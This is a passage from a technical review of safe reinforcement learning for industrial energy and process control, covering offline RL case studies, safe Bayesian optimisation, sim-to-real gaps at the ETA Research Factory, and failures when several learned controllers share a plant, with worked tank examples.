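In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) described a system for coal-fired power stations that they believed was the first use of offline RL on a critical industrial process. They used one to two years of records from hundreds of sensors and left out older data because the equipment had changed. The policy gave values for 30 to 50 settings, such as valve positions, to raise combustion efficiency and reduce nitrogen oxides. A Lagrangian multiplier penalised breaches of limits on load, pressure and temperature.

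The records covered only the operators' habits, so the team also trained a neural network to simulate the boiler. It then checked each simulated record in two ways before using it. The algorithm made small random changes to the inputs and discarded the record if the prediction varied too much. It also scored how common similar situations were in the real data. If the score p was below a threshold l, it reduced the reward to

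r / (1 + κ(l − p))

With κ = 5, a record 0.2 below the threshold keeps half its reward. The formula works only if rewards are positive. With the tank's reward of −u, it would change −1 to −0.5 and make a doubtful action look better, so the engineer would first have to add a constant to make the rewards positive.

DeepThermal advised operators at four power stations. In tests at two of them, operators followed its recommendations for one to two hours, and the highest efficiency reached in each test was 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points above the efficiency at the start. A gain of that size is worthwhile, because half a point on a 600 MW unit saves more than 4,000 tonnes of coal a year. But efficiency fluctuates anyway, so the highest value in an hour will usually be above the first one. The team did not report comparable periods in which operators worked without the advice.

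Later, in the 2,000-hour data-centre trial, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) let the policy control the fans and water valves directly rather than give advice. To learn from limited data, they trained one model to predict the next state and another to infer the previous one, and penalised inconsistencies between the two models.

The reported savings range from 14 to 21%, but only those of 14 to 18% come from tests in the same week as the PID baseline, in May. The savings of 20 and 21% were measured over 55 and 24 hours in autumn and compared with the same May baseline, so the season may have contributed. All the figures count only the electricity used by the air-cooling units. The policy slowed the fans and opened the cold-water valves slightly further, which may have made the chillers use a little more electricity.

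The team also compared several methods on a test rig with 22 servers. CQL, a widely used offline algorithm, used little energy but let the cold air exceed its 22 °C limit. Training on records of safe operation therefore does not guarantee a safe policy.

### Cautious exploration on the plant

*Safe Bayesian optimisation* tunes a few numbers in an existing controller, such as the gains of a PID loop, by running trials on the plant. After each trial, a statistical model predicts a safety measure for every untested setting θ, with a mean μ(θ) and an uncertainty σ(θ). The algorithm starts from a setting known to be safe and tries only those for which

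μ(θ) − βσ(θ) ≥ h

where h is the safety threshold and β sets the degree of caution. Each trial reduces the uncertainty about similar settings, so the set of permitted settings can grow.

The guarantee depends on β, which researchers usually guess. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) report that, to their knowledge, all earlier implementations of the most popular algorithm replaced the theoretical value with a rule of thumb such as β = 2, which voids the guarantee. The theoretical value requires a bound on the unknown function's complexity, which engineers have no established way to obtain. In *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) reviewed 110 studies on physical equipment and cite one that reported safety violations caused by wrong settings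 in its statistical model.

Fiedler and colleagues propose a method that needs only limits on the measurement error and on how much the safety measure can change for a given change in the setting. Suppose the tank's owner wants the lowest setpoint that keeps the water at 45 °C or above all day. The engineer assumes that lowering the setpoint by 1 °C lowers the day's minimum by at most 1.5 °C, and that the thermometer is accurate to within 0.3 °C. At a setpoint of 55 °C, the minimum reading is 52 °C. A setpoint d degrees lower is safe if 52 − 0.3 − 1.5d ≥ 45, so the next trial can go down to 50.6 °C. If the minimum reading there is 47.6 °C, the following trial can go down to 49.1 °C, and the steps keep shrinking near the limit.

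These numbers are easier to justify than β, but they can still be wrong. If the trials take place in mild weather, the minimum in January may be several degrees lower at the same setpoint. The method can also tune only a handful of settings, because it checks every point on a grid, and ten gains with ten values each give 10 billion points. A variant by the same team avoids the grid, but a neural network with thousands of parameters still has far too many for engineers to tune through trials that each take minutes or days.

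### The ETA Research Factory trial

The ETA Research Factory in Darmstadt is a full-size test site for industrial energy systems. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a trial of RL on the factory's high-temperature heating network. Two combined heat and power units burn gas to produce heat and electricity, and a gas boiler produces only heat. A storage tank can take in or release heat on command, and a separate buffer tank sits between the heat sources and the consumers.

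The water should reach 70 °C when the factory is producing and 55 °C when it is only heating the building. The middle of the buffer tank must stay between 45 and 85 °C during production, as in the example tank, and between 40 and 85 °C otherwise.

The policy made supervisory decisions every 3 minutes, while the existing local controls continued to operate the pumps and valves. It could switch each of the three heat sources off or run it at one of two setpoints, and it could charge, discharge or idle the storage tank, which gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations. An action mask kept each power unit running for at least 3 hours after it started, to limit wear. If the buffer temperature left its permitted range, the plant's controller restored the usual rules until it returned.

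The team trained the policy on a physical model of the network in seven-day episodes. They had calibrated the model with plant data, and in a two-day check its totals differed from the measurements by 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. Several calibrated parameters ended at the edge of their allowed range. This often means a parameter is compensating for something the model lacks, though measurement errors can have the same effect.

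The trial compared the policy with the plant's usual rules over 90 simulated days and 3 real ones.

| Measure | Simulation, rules | Simulation, RL | Plant, rules | Plant, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Average run of the power units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
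| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Total reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

The policy ran stably on the plant but lost its advantage in cost, temperature and efficiency. The fallback did not correct the cool water because it acts only when the buffer reaches its limits. During production, the water can be well below its 70 °C target while the buffer is still above 45 °C.

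Three days are too few to tell which controller is cheaper. The team gave both controllers the same heat demand and operating modes, but could not start them with the same amount of stored heat. On the example tank, starting 20 °C warmer saves 10 units of heat, about 2% of what the heater uses in three days at average demand, while the cost difference at the factory was only 3.6%. Over 90 days, the same saving would be less than 0.1%. The team reported costs per kWh, which makes runs easier to compare but does not fully correct for heat already stored at the start.

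The temperature result is harder to dismiss. If the shortfall is an average over time, a run that started 20 K too cold and recovered steadily over six hours would add only about 0.8 K to a three-day average, but the difference was 2.4 K. The policy therefore probably did supply heat less reliably during those days, though we can't tell from a single run how much the result would vary in other weeks.

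The 90 simulated days also covered different conditions from the 3 real ones, so not all of the change is due to errors in the model. Simulating the same three days from the measured starting temperatures would separate the effect of the conditions from that of the model errors. Other researchers may be able to do this, because *Supplementary Material* (Lademann, Clement and colleagues, 2026) includes operating data and results from the factory, including runs with MPC.

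### Why the savings disappeared

Some weaknesses affected the policy both in simulation and on the plant. They can explain why it saved less than it might have, but they probably don't explain why it saved less on the plant than in simulation.

The policy knew the current electricity price and heat demand but had no forecast of either, so it could not plan to charge the storage before an expensive period. It kept switching the storage between charging and discharging and never used the second power unit. This steadied the temperature but did not take advantage of changing prices. The factory's tariff follows the day-ahead market, where prices are set the day before, so price forecasts would have been easy to add.

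Delayed reward can have the same effect. Suppose the tank stores heat bought at the night price of 1 point and uses it 12 hours later, when heat costs 3 points. The saving comes 240 steps after the purchase, so with a discount factor γ it counts for 3γ²⁴⁰ points. At γ = 0.99 that is 0.27 points, less than the night price, so the policy learns not to store the heat. Storage is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.9954. Lademann and colleagues think their discount factor gave too little weight to later savings, even though they had searched for a good value.

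They also suspect the weights in the reward, which combined money with penalties for cool water, frequent starts and short runs. However, bad weights do not explain the cool water on the plant, because the policy would have earned a higher reward by controlling the plant as the rules did. Its total reward there was −297, compared with −95 for the rules.

The drop must come mainly from differences between the simulator and the plant. A sign of this is that the same policy ran the power units for an average of 4.4 hours in simulation and 10.8 hours on the plant.

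Part of the plant's state was hidden, because hot water floats on cold water in a storage tank and three sensors cannot locate the boundary between them. Suppose the sensors are at 10%, 50% and 90% of the tank's height, with water at 80 °C above the boundary and 50 °C below it. The readings are 50, 50 and 80 °C whether the boundary is at 55% or 85% of the height, but the tank holds three times as much hot water in the first case. A policy can learn from the simulator how much heat the tank usually holds when the sensors give such readings. If the layers mix differently in the real tank, the policy will misjudge how long the heat will last.

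The model also had a 5% error in total gas use, and its hourly errors may be larger because they can cancel out in the total. If the tank's real heater is 5% weaker than the simulated one, the water will be 0.75 °C cooler after an hour at average demand than the simulator predicts. Feedback corrects most of this difference if the policy keeps some margin, but a policy that has learned to wait until the last moment before heating may start too late.

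Equipment may also respond to a command differently than the simulator assumes. Manufacturers often don't disclose the details of their local controls, so a boiler may delay its start for reasons the model doesn't include. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a trial in home heating, lists this mismatch among its main difficulties, along with starting the controller safely and keeping its learning reliable in live use. In that trial, RL took less engineering work than MPC, but MPC performed better once the comparison accounted for comfort.

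A simulator that was accurate at first can gradually become inaccurate as the plant changes. Heat exchangers get dirty, engines lose efficiency, and owners add equipment or change tariffs. Ageing probably didn't matter much within the three days in Darmstadt.

Sensors also fail or drift. If the tank's thermometer starts to read 5 °C too high, a policy that holds the reading at 65 °C keeps the water at 60 °C. An intruder in the control network could have a similar effect by sending false readings chosen to look normal. Independent sensors, checks against physical laws and restricted network access protect against both sensor faults and false readings.

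### Closing the gap

*Domain randomisation* trains the policy on many versions of the simulator. At the start of each episode, the program picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, such as the heater's strength, from a range around its best estimate. The policy has to perform well across all of these ranges.

If the training range extends down to the scaled heater, at 1.6 °C per step, the tank's policy needs only a slightly wider margin. If it extends down to 1.2 °C, a heater at the bottom of that range cannot keep up with the highest demand of 1.5 °C per step, and the tank loses 6 °C an hour. The policy can prepare for this only by keeping the water hotter all the time, which wastes heat if the real heater is fine. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that wide ranges also make training harder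 and less stable. It recommends combining the policy with a model-based controller, which needs only an approximate model of the machine.

Most of the evidence comes from robots, and it is mixed. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) cites many successful transfers, but notes that the known theoretical bounds on the sim-to-real gap assume a finite set of actions, so they would not cover a valve that can take any position. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a four-legged robot for which randomisation alone was not enough. Its designers first had to improve the model of its motors, and then randomised only what they still didn't know. In *Quantifying and Visualizing Sim-to-Real Gaps* (2025), randomisation helped a simple robot across a wide range of conditions but made the mismatch worse near its normal ones,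 because training put too much weight on easy cases. In a plant that runs mostly near one operating point, that loss could outweigh the gain.

Recalibration corrects the simulator with new plant data. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) proposes to do this automatically, updating quantities such as fan efficiency as equipment ages. But the factory's policy failed to save money even though its simulator had been calibrated. Recalibration can adjust the numbers in a model, but it cannot add a delay or a layer of hot water that the model leaves out.

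Engineers also need to notice when the plant has changed, for example by comparing each measurement with the model's prediction. Suppose the tank's demand is metered and the prediction is normally off by about 0.2 °C per step. If the thermometer sticks while the heater is at half power and nobody is drawing water, the next prediction is off by 1 °C, which is easy to detect. If the heater has lost 5% of its strength, the difference at average demand is only 0.0375 °C per step, and engineers must average about 256 steps, or 13 hours, to distinguish it from ordinary variation.

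This check would miss a slowly drifting thermometer. The tank equation predicts changes in temperature, and a constant error cancels out when the program subtracts one reading from the next. A drift of 0.1 °C a week adds only 0.00003 °C per step. Detecting the drift requires a second thermometer or regular calibration.

When the plant has changed, the engineer can retrain the policy. The DeepThermal team planned to do so every few months with new data. Stenger and colleagues describe versions of Bayesian optimisation that adjust a controller's settings as equipment wears, either by modelling the change or by discarding old data. According to Lademann and colleagues, retraining generally includes a new search for good training settings. The retrained policy also has to be tested again. Once a policy has run the plant for a year, the newest records mainly cover its own choices, so it is harder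 to learn whether other choices would work better.

### Examining and commissioning a trained policy

Engineers can find some faults before a policy controls anything. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined a policy for a tool factory's compressed-air system. Two variable-speed compressors and one fixed-speed compressor, each rated at 30 kW, feed about 5 m³ of storage. The team built a simulator from physical laws and two weeks of factory measurements, and trained the policy to use little electricity without letting the pressure get too high.

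They then ran the policy in the simulator with recorded demand. On a representative day it used about 4% less energy than the factory's own controller, mainly by keeping the pressure lower, and stayed below the 8 bar limit. The policy never ran the real compressors, so the estimated saving depends on the simulator's accuracy. A model error as large as the one in Darmstadt could exceed the whole saving.

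The study's tests of how the policy makes decisions are more useful. In one, the team held the pressure fixed at values from 7.9 to 8.3 bar and gradually raised the forecast demand. The policy increased compressor output and switched on additional machines in steps, as an engineer would expect. An engineer could test the tank's policy the same way by raising the temperature from 45 to 85 °C and checking that the heater command falls.

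Another test measured how much a small change in each input altered the output, averaged over 800 random states. A third used SHAP, a method that divides the difference between a decision and the average decision among the inputs. In both, pressure had the most influence. The next demand forecast usually came second, though SHAP ranked one compressor's current output above it in one configuration. A barely trained policy relied most on a compressor's current output, so these rankings can reveal a policy that has learned the wrong thing.

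These tests check the policy's response to each input separately, so they do not show whether the pressure will stay stable when the policy's decisions affect later measurements. The random states may also include combinations that never occur in the factory. A policy that relies mainly on pressure is especially vulnerable to a faulty pressure sensor. The team did not report a test with false readings, but could easily add one by simulating a sensor that sticks or drifts and recording how far the true pressure moves before anything intervenes.

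The remaining uncertainty is a reason to hand over control gradually. The team at JSR ran its policy on live data before connecting it to the valves. At the data centre, the operator first let the policy control 4 of the 11 cooling units in a room, then 6 and finally all 11. The team there also ran the policy and the PID controllers for 14 days each on the same four units. Both kept the cold air below 25 °C, and the policy used less energy at every level of server load.

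Giving a policy control of only a few units at a time limits the damage it can do, because conventional controllers still run the rest. But those controllers can also compensate for the policy's mistakes and make them harder to detect. If the policy supplies too little cooling, the PID loops on the other seven units may supply more and keep the room cool. The test with four units is therefore weak evidence of how the policy would perform if it controlled all 11, and temperatures and energy use need to be compared again at each stage.

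## What goes wrong when several learned controllers share a plant?

Two controllers that each keep a plant within its limits when running alone can breach those limits when they run together. Both affect the same temperature, pressure or voltage, and one controller's training or safety filter often doesn't account for the other. Most of the evidence comes from simulated electricity networks. Some failures, such as oscillation, also occur with conventional controllers, but learned controllers have additional problems during training.

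### Why plants have several controllers

One reason to use several controllers is the size of the plant. Each extra valve multiplies the number of possible command combinations, and the equipment may be far apart. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Resources Allocation Optimization* (2025) recommends several agents for power grids because the devices are many and widely spread. The simulated networks in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) have 6, 22 and 38 agents, each controlling one solar inverter, the device that connects solar panels to the grid.

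A plant may also have units that do different jobs or enter service at different times, as at Fadhili, where Yokogawa introduced its agents in phases. Or the equipment may have several owners, who may not want to share data and may have opposing aims. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a set of simulated power-system tasks. In one, five generating companies bid into the same market, and each company's agent is rewarded only for that company's profit. Together the agents made £395,000 a day, compared with £6,900 when every company bid at cost. The benchmark also counts overloaded power lines, but no agent's reward includes a penalty for them.

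Controllers that share a plant affect each other through its equipment, even if they exchange no data. Boilers that feed one steam main all change its pressure. When one fan supplies several rooms, sending more air to a warm room changes the duct pressure, the fan's power use, the cooling load and the air available to the other rooms, as *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026) describes. Storage links controllers over time, because heat that one uses in the morning is unavailable to another in the evening. On a power grid, a charging battery lowers the voltage at neighbouring houses as well as its own.

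### Two filters that ignore each other

Suppose the tank gets a second heater of equal power, so that

T' = T + 2u₁ + 2u₂ − w

Each heater has its own policy and its own barrier filter. The filter lets the margin below the 85 °C limit shrink by at most 60% per step, without accounting for the other heater. At 83 °C, each filter allows u = 0.6. With no demand, one heater alone would raise the tank to 84.2 °C, but the two together raise it to 85.4 °C. Both filters then switch their heaters off, but the water stays too hot until someone draws some.

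Two filters at 60% together let the margin shrink by 120%, so the tank exceeds the limit whenever both policies request as much heat as their filters allow and nobody draws water. In the worst case, the tank starts at about 81.7 °C, where each filter still allows full power, and reaches 85.7 °C. Testing each heater separately would not reveal the fault, because each filter works correctly alone. The tank stays above the lower limit because each filter requires enough heat to meet the whole demand, so the tank gets more than it needs.

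Liu, Giraldo and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Reinforcement Learning Using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation*, found a similar failure in a simulated low-voltage network where three RL policies each controlled a battery. The team trained each policy separately on a model built from one smart meter's data, and in that model no other battery responded to the voltage. Each policy reduced voltage breaches when it ran alone. When all three ran, the batteries charged at the same time and pushed the voltage below the lower limit of 95% of its nominal value.

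According to Liu and colleagues, a policy trained this way learns larger corrections than the network needs because it had to correct the voltage by itself during training. None of the policies was running close to a limit to save money. The batteries could deliver 60 kW and store 3 MWh, far more than a normal household battery, so the effect would probably be smaller in a real street with three batteries, though it might not be with hundreds of small ones.

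### Each learner changes the others' environment

RL uses past records to predict what an action will do. With two heaters, the next temperature also depends on the other heater's policy. For heater 1, the probability of reaching temperature T' is

P₁(T' | T, u₁) = Σ P(T' | T, u₁, u₂) π₂(u₂ | T)

where the sum covers all the commands u₂ that heater 2 might choose, and π₂ is its policy. If π₂ changes, so does P₁, although the tank is the same. At 60 °C with no demand, half power from heater 1 leads to 61 °C if heater 2 is off and 63 °C if it is at full power. Records from before the change then mislead heater 1's training. Researchers call this *non-stationarity*. As *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out, an agent's expected reward can change even if its own policy and the environment stay the same, and the usual proofs that RL converges no longer apply.

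Training can then cycle without settling. At a steady demand of 0.75, the tank needs a total heater command of 0.375. Suppose both heaters are off at first, and in each round of training both learn to supply whatever part of that total the other didn't supply in the previous round. After one round each supplies 0.375, so the tank gets twice the heat it needs and warms by 0.75 °C per step. In the next round, each learns that the other already covers the demand and switches off. The cycle repeats as long as both learn at the same time. If they learn in turn, heater 1 supplies 0.375, heater 2 stays off, and training settles after one round.

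*Harnessing Implicit Cooperation* (2026), a study of local energy markets, lists oscillation and poor equilibria among the results of independent learning. In a poor equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own policy, although a joint change would help them all. The two-valve example for FKDPP had the same problem. But in another task from *PowerZooJax*, twelve agents that learned independently on one network did better than a conventional controller.

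### A shared reward hides who caused a breach

Agents that work for one owner often share a reward. Each agent then has to work out how much of the result its own action caused, a problem called *credit assignment*. Suppose the agents controlling the two heaters both receive a penalty when the tank passes 85 °C. At 83 °C, agent 1 sets its heater to 30% of full power, agent 2 chooses full power, and the tank reaches 85.6 °C. Agent 1's data now link a 30% command with a breach, although that command alone would have heated the tank only to 83.6 °C.

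If heater 2's commands vary independently, their effect averages out over many records, but more agents require more records. If the agents have equal influence, the variation caused by the others is proportional to their number, so an agent in a team of twelve needs about 11 times as many records as one in a pair. In tests on simulated drones, *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) found that the success rate dropped drastically with a shared reward as the task grew, but dropped less with individual rewards.

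Individual rewards are harder to define for a shared limit. If both heaters are set to 0.6 at 83 °C, setting either one to 0.4 would have prevented the breach, so the breach can't be attributed to one heater alone.

The twelve agents in *PowerZooJax* control four batteries, four solar inverters and four flexible loads. They share a reward for reducing the power lost in the lines, and any of them can cause a voltage breach. One version of training puts a fixed penalty on breaches, and another uses the Lagrangian method with a single multiplier for the whole team. Pan, Liu and colleagues compared the two versions with conventional droop control and with no control. The last column counts breaches of a narrower voltage band than the one used in training.

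| Control | Power lost (MW) | Half-hour steps in breach per day |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, fixed penalty | 0.1974 | 4.9 |
| Droop control | 0.2031 | 6.0 |
| Agents, shared multiplier | 0.2051 | 7.9 |
| No control | 0.2052 | 8.7 |

The shared multiplier raises the penalty for all twelve agents no matter which one caused the breach, which may have made them too cautious to do much. But credit assignment is probably not the whole explanation. On a different network in the same benchmark, a single controller trained with a Lagrangian method also did worse than one trained without it, cutting losses by 16% instead of 34% and breaching the voltage limits more often. Breaches there soon became so rare that the multiplier had little to respond to. The twelve agents had the same problem, because the network hardly left the band they trained on.

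### Loops that fight

Controllers can also disturb each other after training. Suppose each heater follows the rule u = 0.6 × (65 − T), clipped to its range, and demand is steady at 0.75. One heater alone corrects 120% of any deviation from the temperature where the tank would settle, so the temperature overshoots by 20% of the deviation, then by 4%, and soon settles. Two heaters together correct 240%, so each overshoot is larger than the last. Clipping stops the growth, but the temperature keeps moving between about 64.3 and 65.3 °C as both heaters switch off and on. The water stays close to its target, so an operator might not notice that the heaters are wearing out.

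For this tank, the loops are stable if the two gains add up to less than 1. Cui, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control*, derived a similar condition for learned controllers on a power network. Each controller measures only its own voltage and adjusts the reactive power of its inverter. The voltage errors v then change according to

v_next = v − X u(v)

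where u(v) lists the controllers' adjustments and the matrix X gives the effect of each inverter on each voltage. The network is stable near its target voltage if the slope of every controller stays between zero and a bound kᵢ, and the bounds together satisfy

diag(k) ≺ 2X⁻¹

This means that 2X⁻¹ minus the diagonal matrix of the bounds is positive definite, so the condition tests all the slopes jointly. The paper gives an example with two controlled points, where

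X = [0.20, −0.16; −0.16, 0.97]

Alone, the first controller would be stable with any slope up to 10 and the second with any slope up to about 2.06. Slopes of 5 and 2 are within these limits, but together they produce an oscillation that grows by about 16% at each step.

Training does not reliably find stable slopes. Cui and colleagues found that neural networks trained without the stability condition could score well and still cause large oscillations. *Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution* (Dong and Cui, 2026) points out that low gains avoid the problem but correct the voltage poorly. Learned policies may need particular care because they can produce rapid, oscillating commands even when they run alone. *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* (2026) addresses this known fault for heat pumps.

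### Late and lost messages

Controllers in different places may depend on a network for measurements or for each other's plans. According to *CALF* (2026), equipment commonly keeps carrying out its last command when a message is lost. When the tank is at 83 °C, a single heater with a 60% filter runs at 0.6 and heats it to 84.2 °C. If the next command is lost, the heater stays at 0.6 and the tank reaches 85.4 °C, the same effect as adding a second heater.

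Delay also lowers the gain that a loop can tolerate. If the heater responds to the temperature from one step earlier, the deviation e from the settling temperature follows

e_next = e − 2k e_previous

where k is the gain. This is stable only for k below 1/2, whereas without the delay k can be anything below 1. A gain of 0.6 that worked with fresh measurements therefore makes the tank oscillate. Conventional battery controllers in *Distributed Cooperative Control of BESSs in AC and DC Hybrid Microgrid* (2026) behaved in the same way. In simulation, a delay of 500 milliseconds caused small oscillations, and a delay of 1,000 milliseconds made the voltage diverge until the team reduced the gains. Losing several links between the batteries had little effect. In *A Connectively Stable and Robust DAPI Control Scheme for Islanded Networks* (2025), by contrast, losing the link between two generators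 made them share the load less evenly and settle more slowly.

Learned policies are also sensitive to delay, particularly when it varies. *Robust Remote Reinforcement Learning over Unreliable Communication Channels using Homomorphic State Encoding* (2025) tested a standard RL algorithm on simulated tasks with a single controller. The algorithm lost 35–45% of its reward with fixed delays and about 80% with random ones. A half-second delay is harmless for a tank that gets a command every 3 minutes, and the main danger there is losing a message entirely.

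Some designs need no messages between controllers. In *One Agent per Zone* (2026), fifteen agents each control one zone of a simulated building. The agents on each floor share an air loop, and all of them read a live signal of the load instead. They had the lowest average annual peak demand of all the controllers tested, but used about 10% more energy than a simple rule. The agents do not use RL to choose actions, although an RL controller also improved when it had the same meters.

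### False messages

A message can also be wrong even if it arrives on time. This is a particular concern with language models, which can produce fluent but false statements. The term "multi-agent system" often refers to a team of such models. *Multi-agent systems for chemical engineering* (Rupprecht, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reviews teams that divide an engineering workflow among models with different knowledge and tools. An RL controller outputs commands rather than text, but if it takes a forecast from another model as an input, a wrong forecast can lead it to issue bad commands.

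*GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) studied false messages in a simulated rural power grid with 15-minute steps. Three learned agents form a chain. A forecaster predicts load and renewable output, an estimator works out the voltages, and a dispatcher sets the batteries and decides how much renewable power to cut. Only the dispatcher is a language model, a very small one with 0.83 million parameters. It learned by imitating an expert controller, so none of the three is an RL controller.

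The study defines a false statement as one that differs from the physical truth by more than a set tolerance, such as 1% of nominal voltage. It injected eight types of error, including wrong units, reversed signs, old messages sent again and slow drifts. GridAnchor, the checking layer, works in four steps:

1. It compares the agents' statements with each other, with measurements and with a linear model of the grid.
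2. A neural network scores each statement for how likely it is to be false, and a statistical test sets the alarm threshold.
3. After an alarm, the program replaces the suspect values and queries the later agents again.
4. If the dispatcher's message still looks wrong, a safety filter with a voltage margin corrects its action.

Bahi and Masrur ran the whole chain for 16 simulated days with about 126 injected episodes of error.

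| Protection | Voltages outside limits | Renewable energy cut (MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0700% | 30.1 |
| Check against a grid simulation, then repair | 0.0002% | 32.2 |
| GridAnchor | 0 | 32.7 |
| Safety filter on every action | 0 | 50.0 |

In the worst case without protection, a unit error in the dispatcher's message pushed the voltage at seven places on the grid above the 5% overvoltage limit, to as much as 6.7%. With GridAnchor, the voltage stayed within the limit at the same step. The simpler check did almost as well, and 16 days were too few to show which was better. The neural network also had no clear advantage in finding false messages. It scored 0.846 on a scale where 1 is perfect detection, while the best standard detector scored 0.837 and a check that recomputed each message several times and knew the tolerances scored 0.874. The network missed most old messages that were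 still consistent with each other.

Errors in the forecaster and estimator spread into the dispatcher's messages, but they led to an unsafe action in only 3 of the 257 episodes in which the study injected errors into those two agents. Most unsafe actions began with errors in the dispatcher itself, so for this grid, checking the final command matters more than checking every message. Checking messages does reduce the renewable energy lost to safety corrections, since the filter that corrected every action without looking for errors cut about 50% more renewable energy than GridAnchor. The 0.07% figure doesn't show how often a real grid would be in danger, because the study chose how many errors to inject.

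### When one controller fails or changes

When one controller fails, the others may have to operate in conditions they didn't encounter in training. Suppose the tank's two heaters each follow u = 0.05 × (65 − T). At a demand of 1.5, they hold the water at 57.5 °C. If one heater stops, the water falls to 50 °C. The remaining heater has enough power to hold 65 °C, but it was tuned on the assumption that the other would supply half the heat.

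A heater stuck at full power is worse, because when nobody is drawing water, the other heater can only switch off, and the tank still gains 2 °C per step. *Distributed Safety Critical Control among Uncontrollable Agents Using Reconstructed Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes the general problem. Designers can split a shared limit into separate limits for each agent, but this fails if one agent can't be made to stay within its limit.

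Training can prepare agents for a missing partner. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026), a policy trained with a fixed team of five simulated drones succeeded much less often as the chance of losing drones rose. A policy trained with teams of various sizes kept a high success rate. Adding more failures during training brought no consistent further benefit. On a simulated microgrid, *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Enhancing Resilience of Microgrids under Extreme Weather Events* (2026) found that losing some agents raised costs only slightly. That network had a simple branching layout, and coordination was harder on a network with loops.

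Retraining one controller can cause trouble even if the new version is better on its own. Suppose both heaters have a gain of 0.3, which is stable because the gains add up to 0.6. The supplier of heater 2 then retrains its controller to respond faster, which raises its gain to 0.8. The new controller passes its tests alone, but the gains now add up to 1.1 and the tank oscillates. Heater 1's earlier test results no longer apply, even though its controller hasn't changed. Switching heater 2 to a fallback controller could have the same effect, so engineers would need to test each policy with the other controller's fallback as well as its policy.

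### Two agents or one?

A single central controller avoids many of these problems, but it has to learn a larger task. *Balancing Specialization and Centralization* (Maus, Atamna and Glasmachers, 2025) compares the two approaches on a simulated recycling plant. A machine sorts mixed material into five containers, and two presses turn the contents into bales. The sorting agent chooses between two sensor modes and earns a reward for purity at every step. The pressing agent can do nothing or send any of the five containers to either press, which gives it 11 options. Most of its reward comes only when it makes bales, and it earns more for whole ones. The central agent chooses among all 22 combinations and earns the sum of both rewards.

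Many pressing commands are impossible at a given moment, for instance because the press is busy. Without action masking, the plant ignores such a command and the agent wastes a step. Under these conditions, all the learned controllers beat random choices but still ended with negative scores. The two specialised agents did best and the central agent did worst. With masking, all the scores became positive, and the central agent finished slightly ahead of the pair.

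A controller with two fixed rules beat every learned one, with or without masking. It chose the sensor mode that suited the most common material on the belt, and it emptied the fullest container as soon as a press was free. Maus and colleagues also paired the learned sorting agent with the pressing rule, but this scored lower than the two rules together. The agent presumably chose between the two sensor modes less well than the one-line rule did.

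The comparison between one agent and two is weak evidence. Maus and colleagues trained each design from a single random seed, so the central agent's small lead with masking could be due to chance. Their ten simulated test runs show how one trained policy performs under different conditions, but not how much the result of training varies. Each agent trained for 100,000 steps, so the pair trained for twice as many in total as the central agent. The simulation also had no sensor noise, and the rules may have suited the simulation unusually well.

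The team also trained the sorting agent first, then the pressing agent with the sorting policy fixed. This avoids the cycle in which each heater keeps reacting to the other's last change, but the sorting agent never adapted to the presses. If cleaner sorting sometimes fills the containers in a pattern that doesn't suit the presses, only the central agent could have learned to give up a little purity for better bales.

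## How can several controllers keep a shared limit?

Several learned controllers can keep a shared limit if one filter checks their commands together, or if each controller has a fixed share of the margin. Training the controllers together also reduces breaches, but it controls only the average number of breaches. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulation.

### Constrained Markov games

A *constrained Markov game* extends the CMDP to several agents. At each step, agent i observes oᵢ, which may be only part of the plant's state s, and chooses an action aᵢ from its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ). The next state depends on all the agents' actions. If the agents work for one owner, they share a reward. As in a CMDP, the goal of training is to find the policies that earn the most reward while keeping the expected total cost within a budget d.

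Researchers define the cost in different ways. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) uses one cost for the whole team, which depends on all the agents' actions, and one budget d. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) gives each agent its own costs and budgets. An agent's cost depends on the state and its own action, so the other agents affect it only by changing later states. The tank with two heaters fits this second definition if both heaters incur the cost of a breach one step late, when 85.4 °C has become the current state.

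Many algorithms for these games use *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training, a critic (the network that estimates values) receives data from the whole plant and sometimes every agent's action. In service, each policy uses only its own measurements, without the critic. This reduces the problem of agents changing each other's environment, because if the critic's records include both heaters' commands, they remain correct when heater 2's policy changes. But the critic's input grows with every agent, and training requires collecting all the data in one place.

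### Updating the agents in turn

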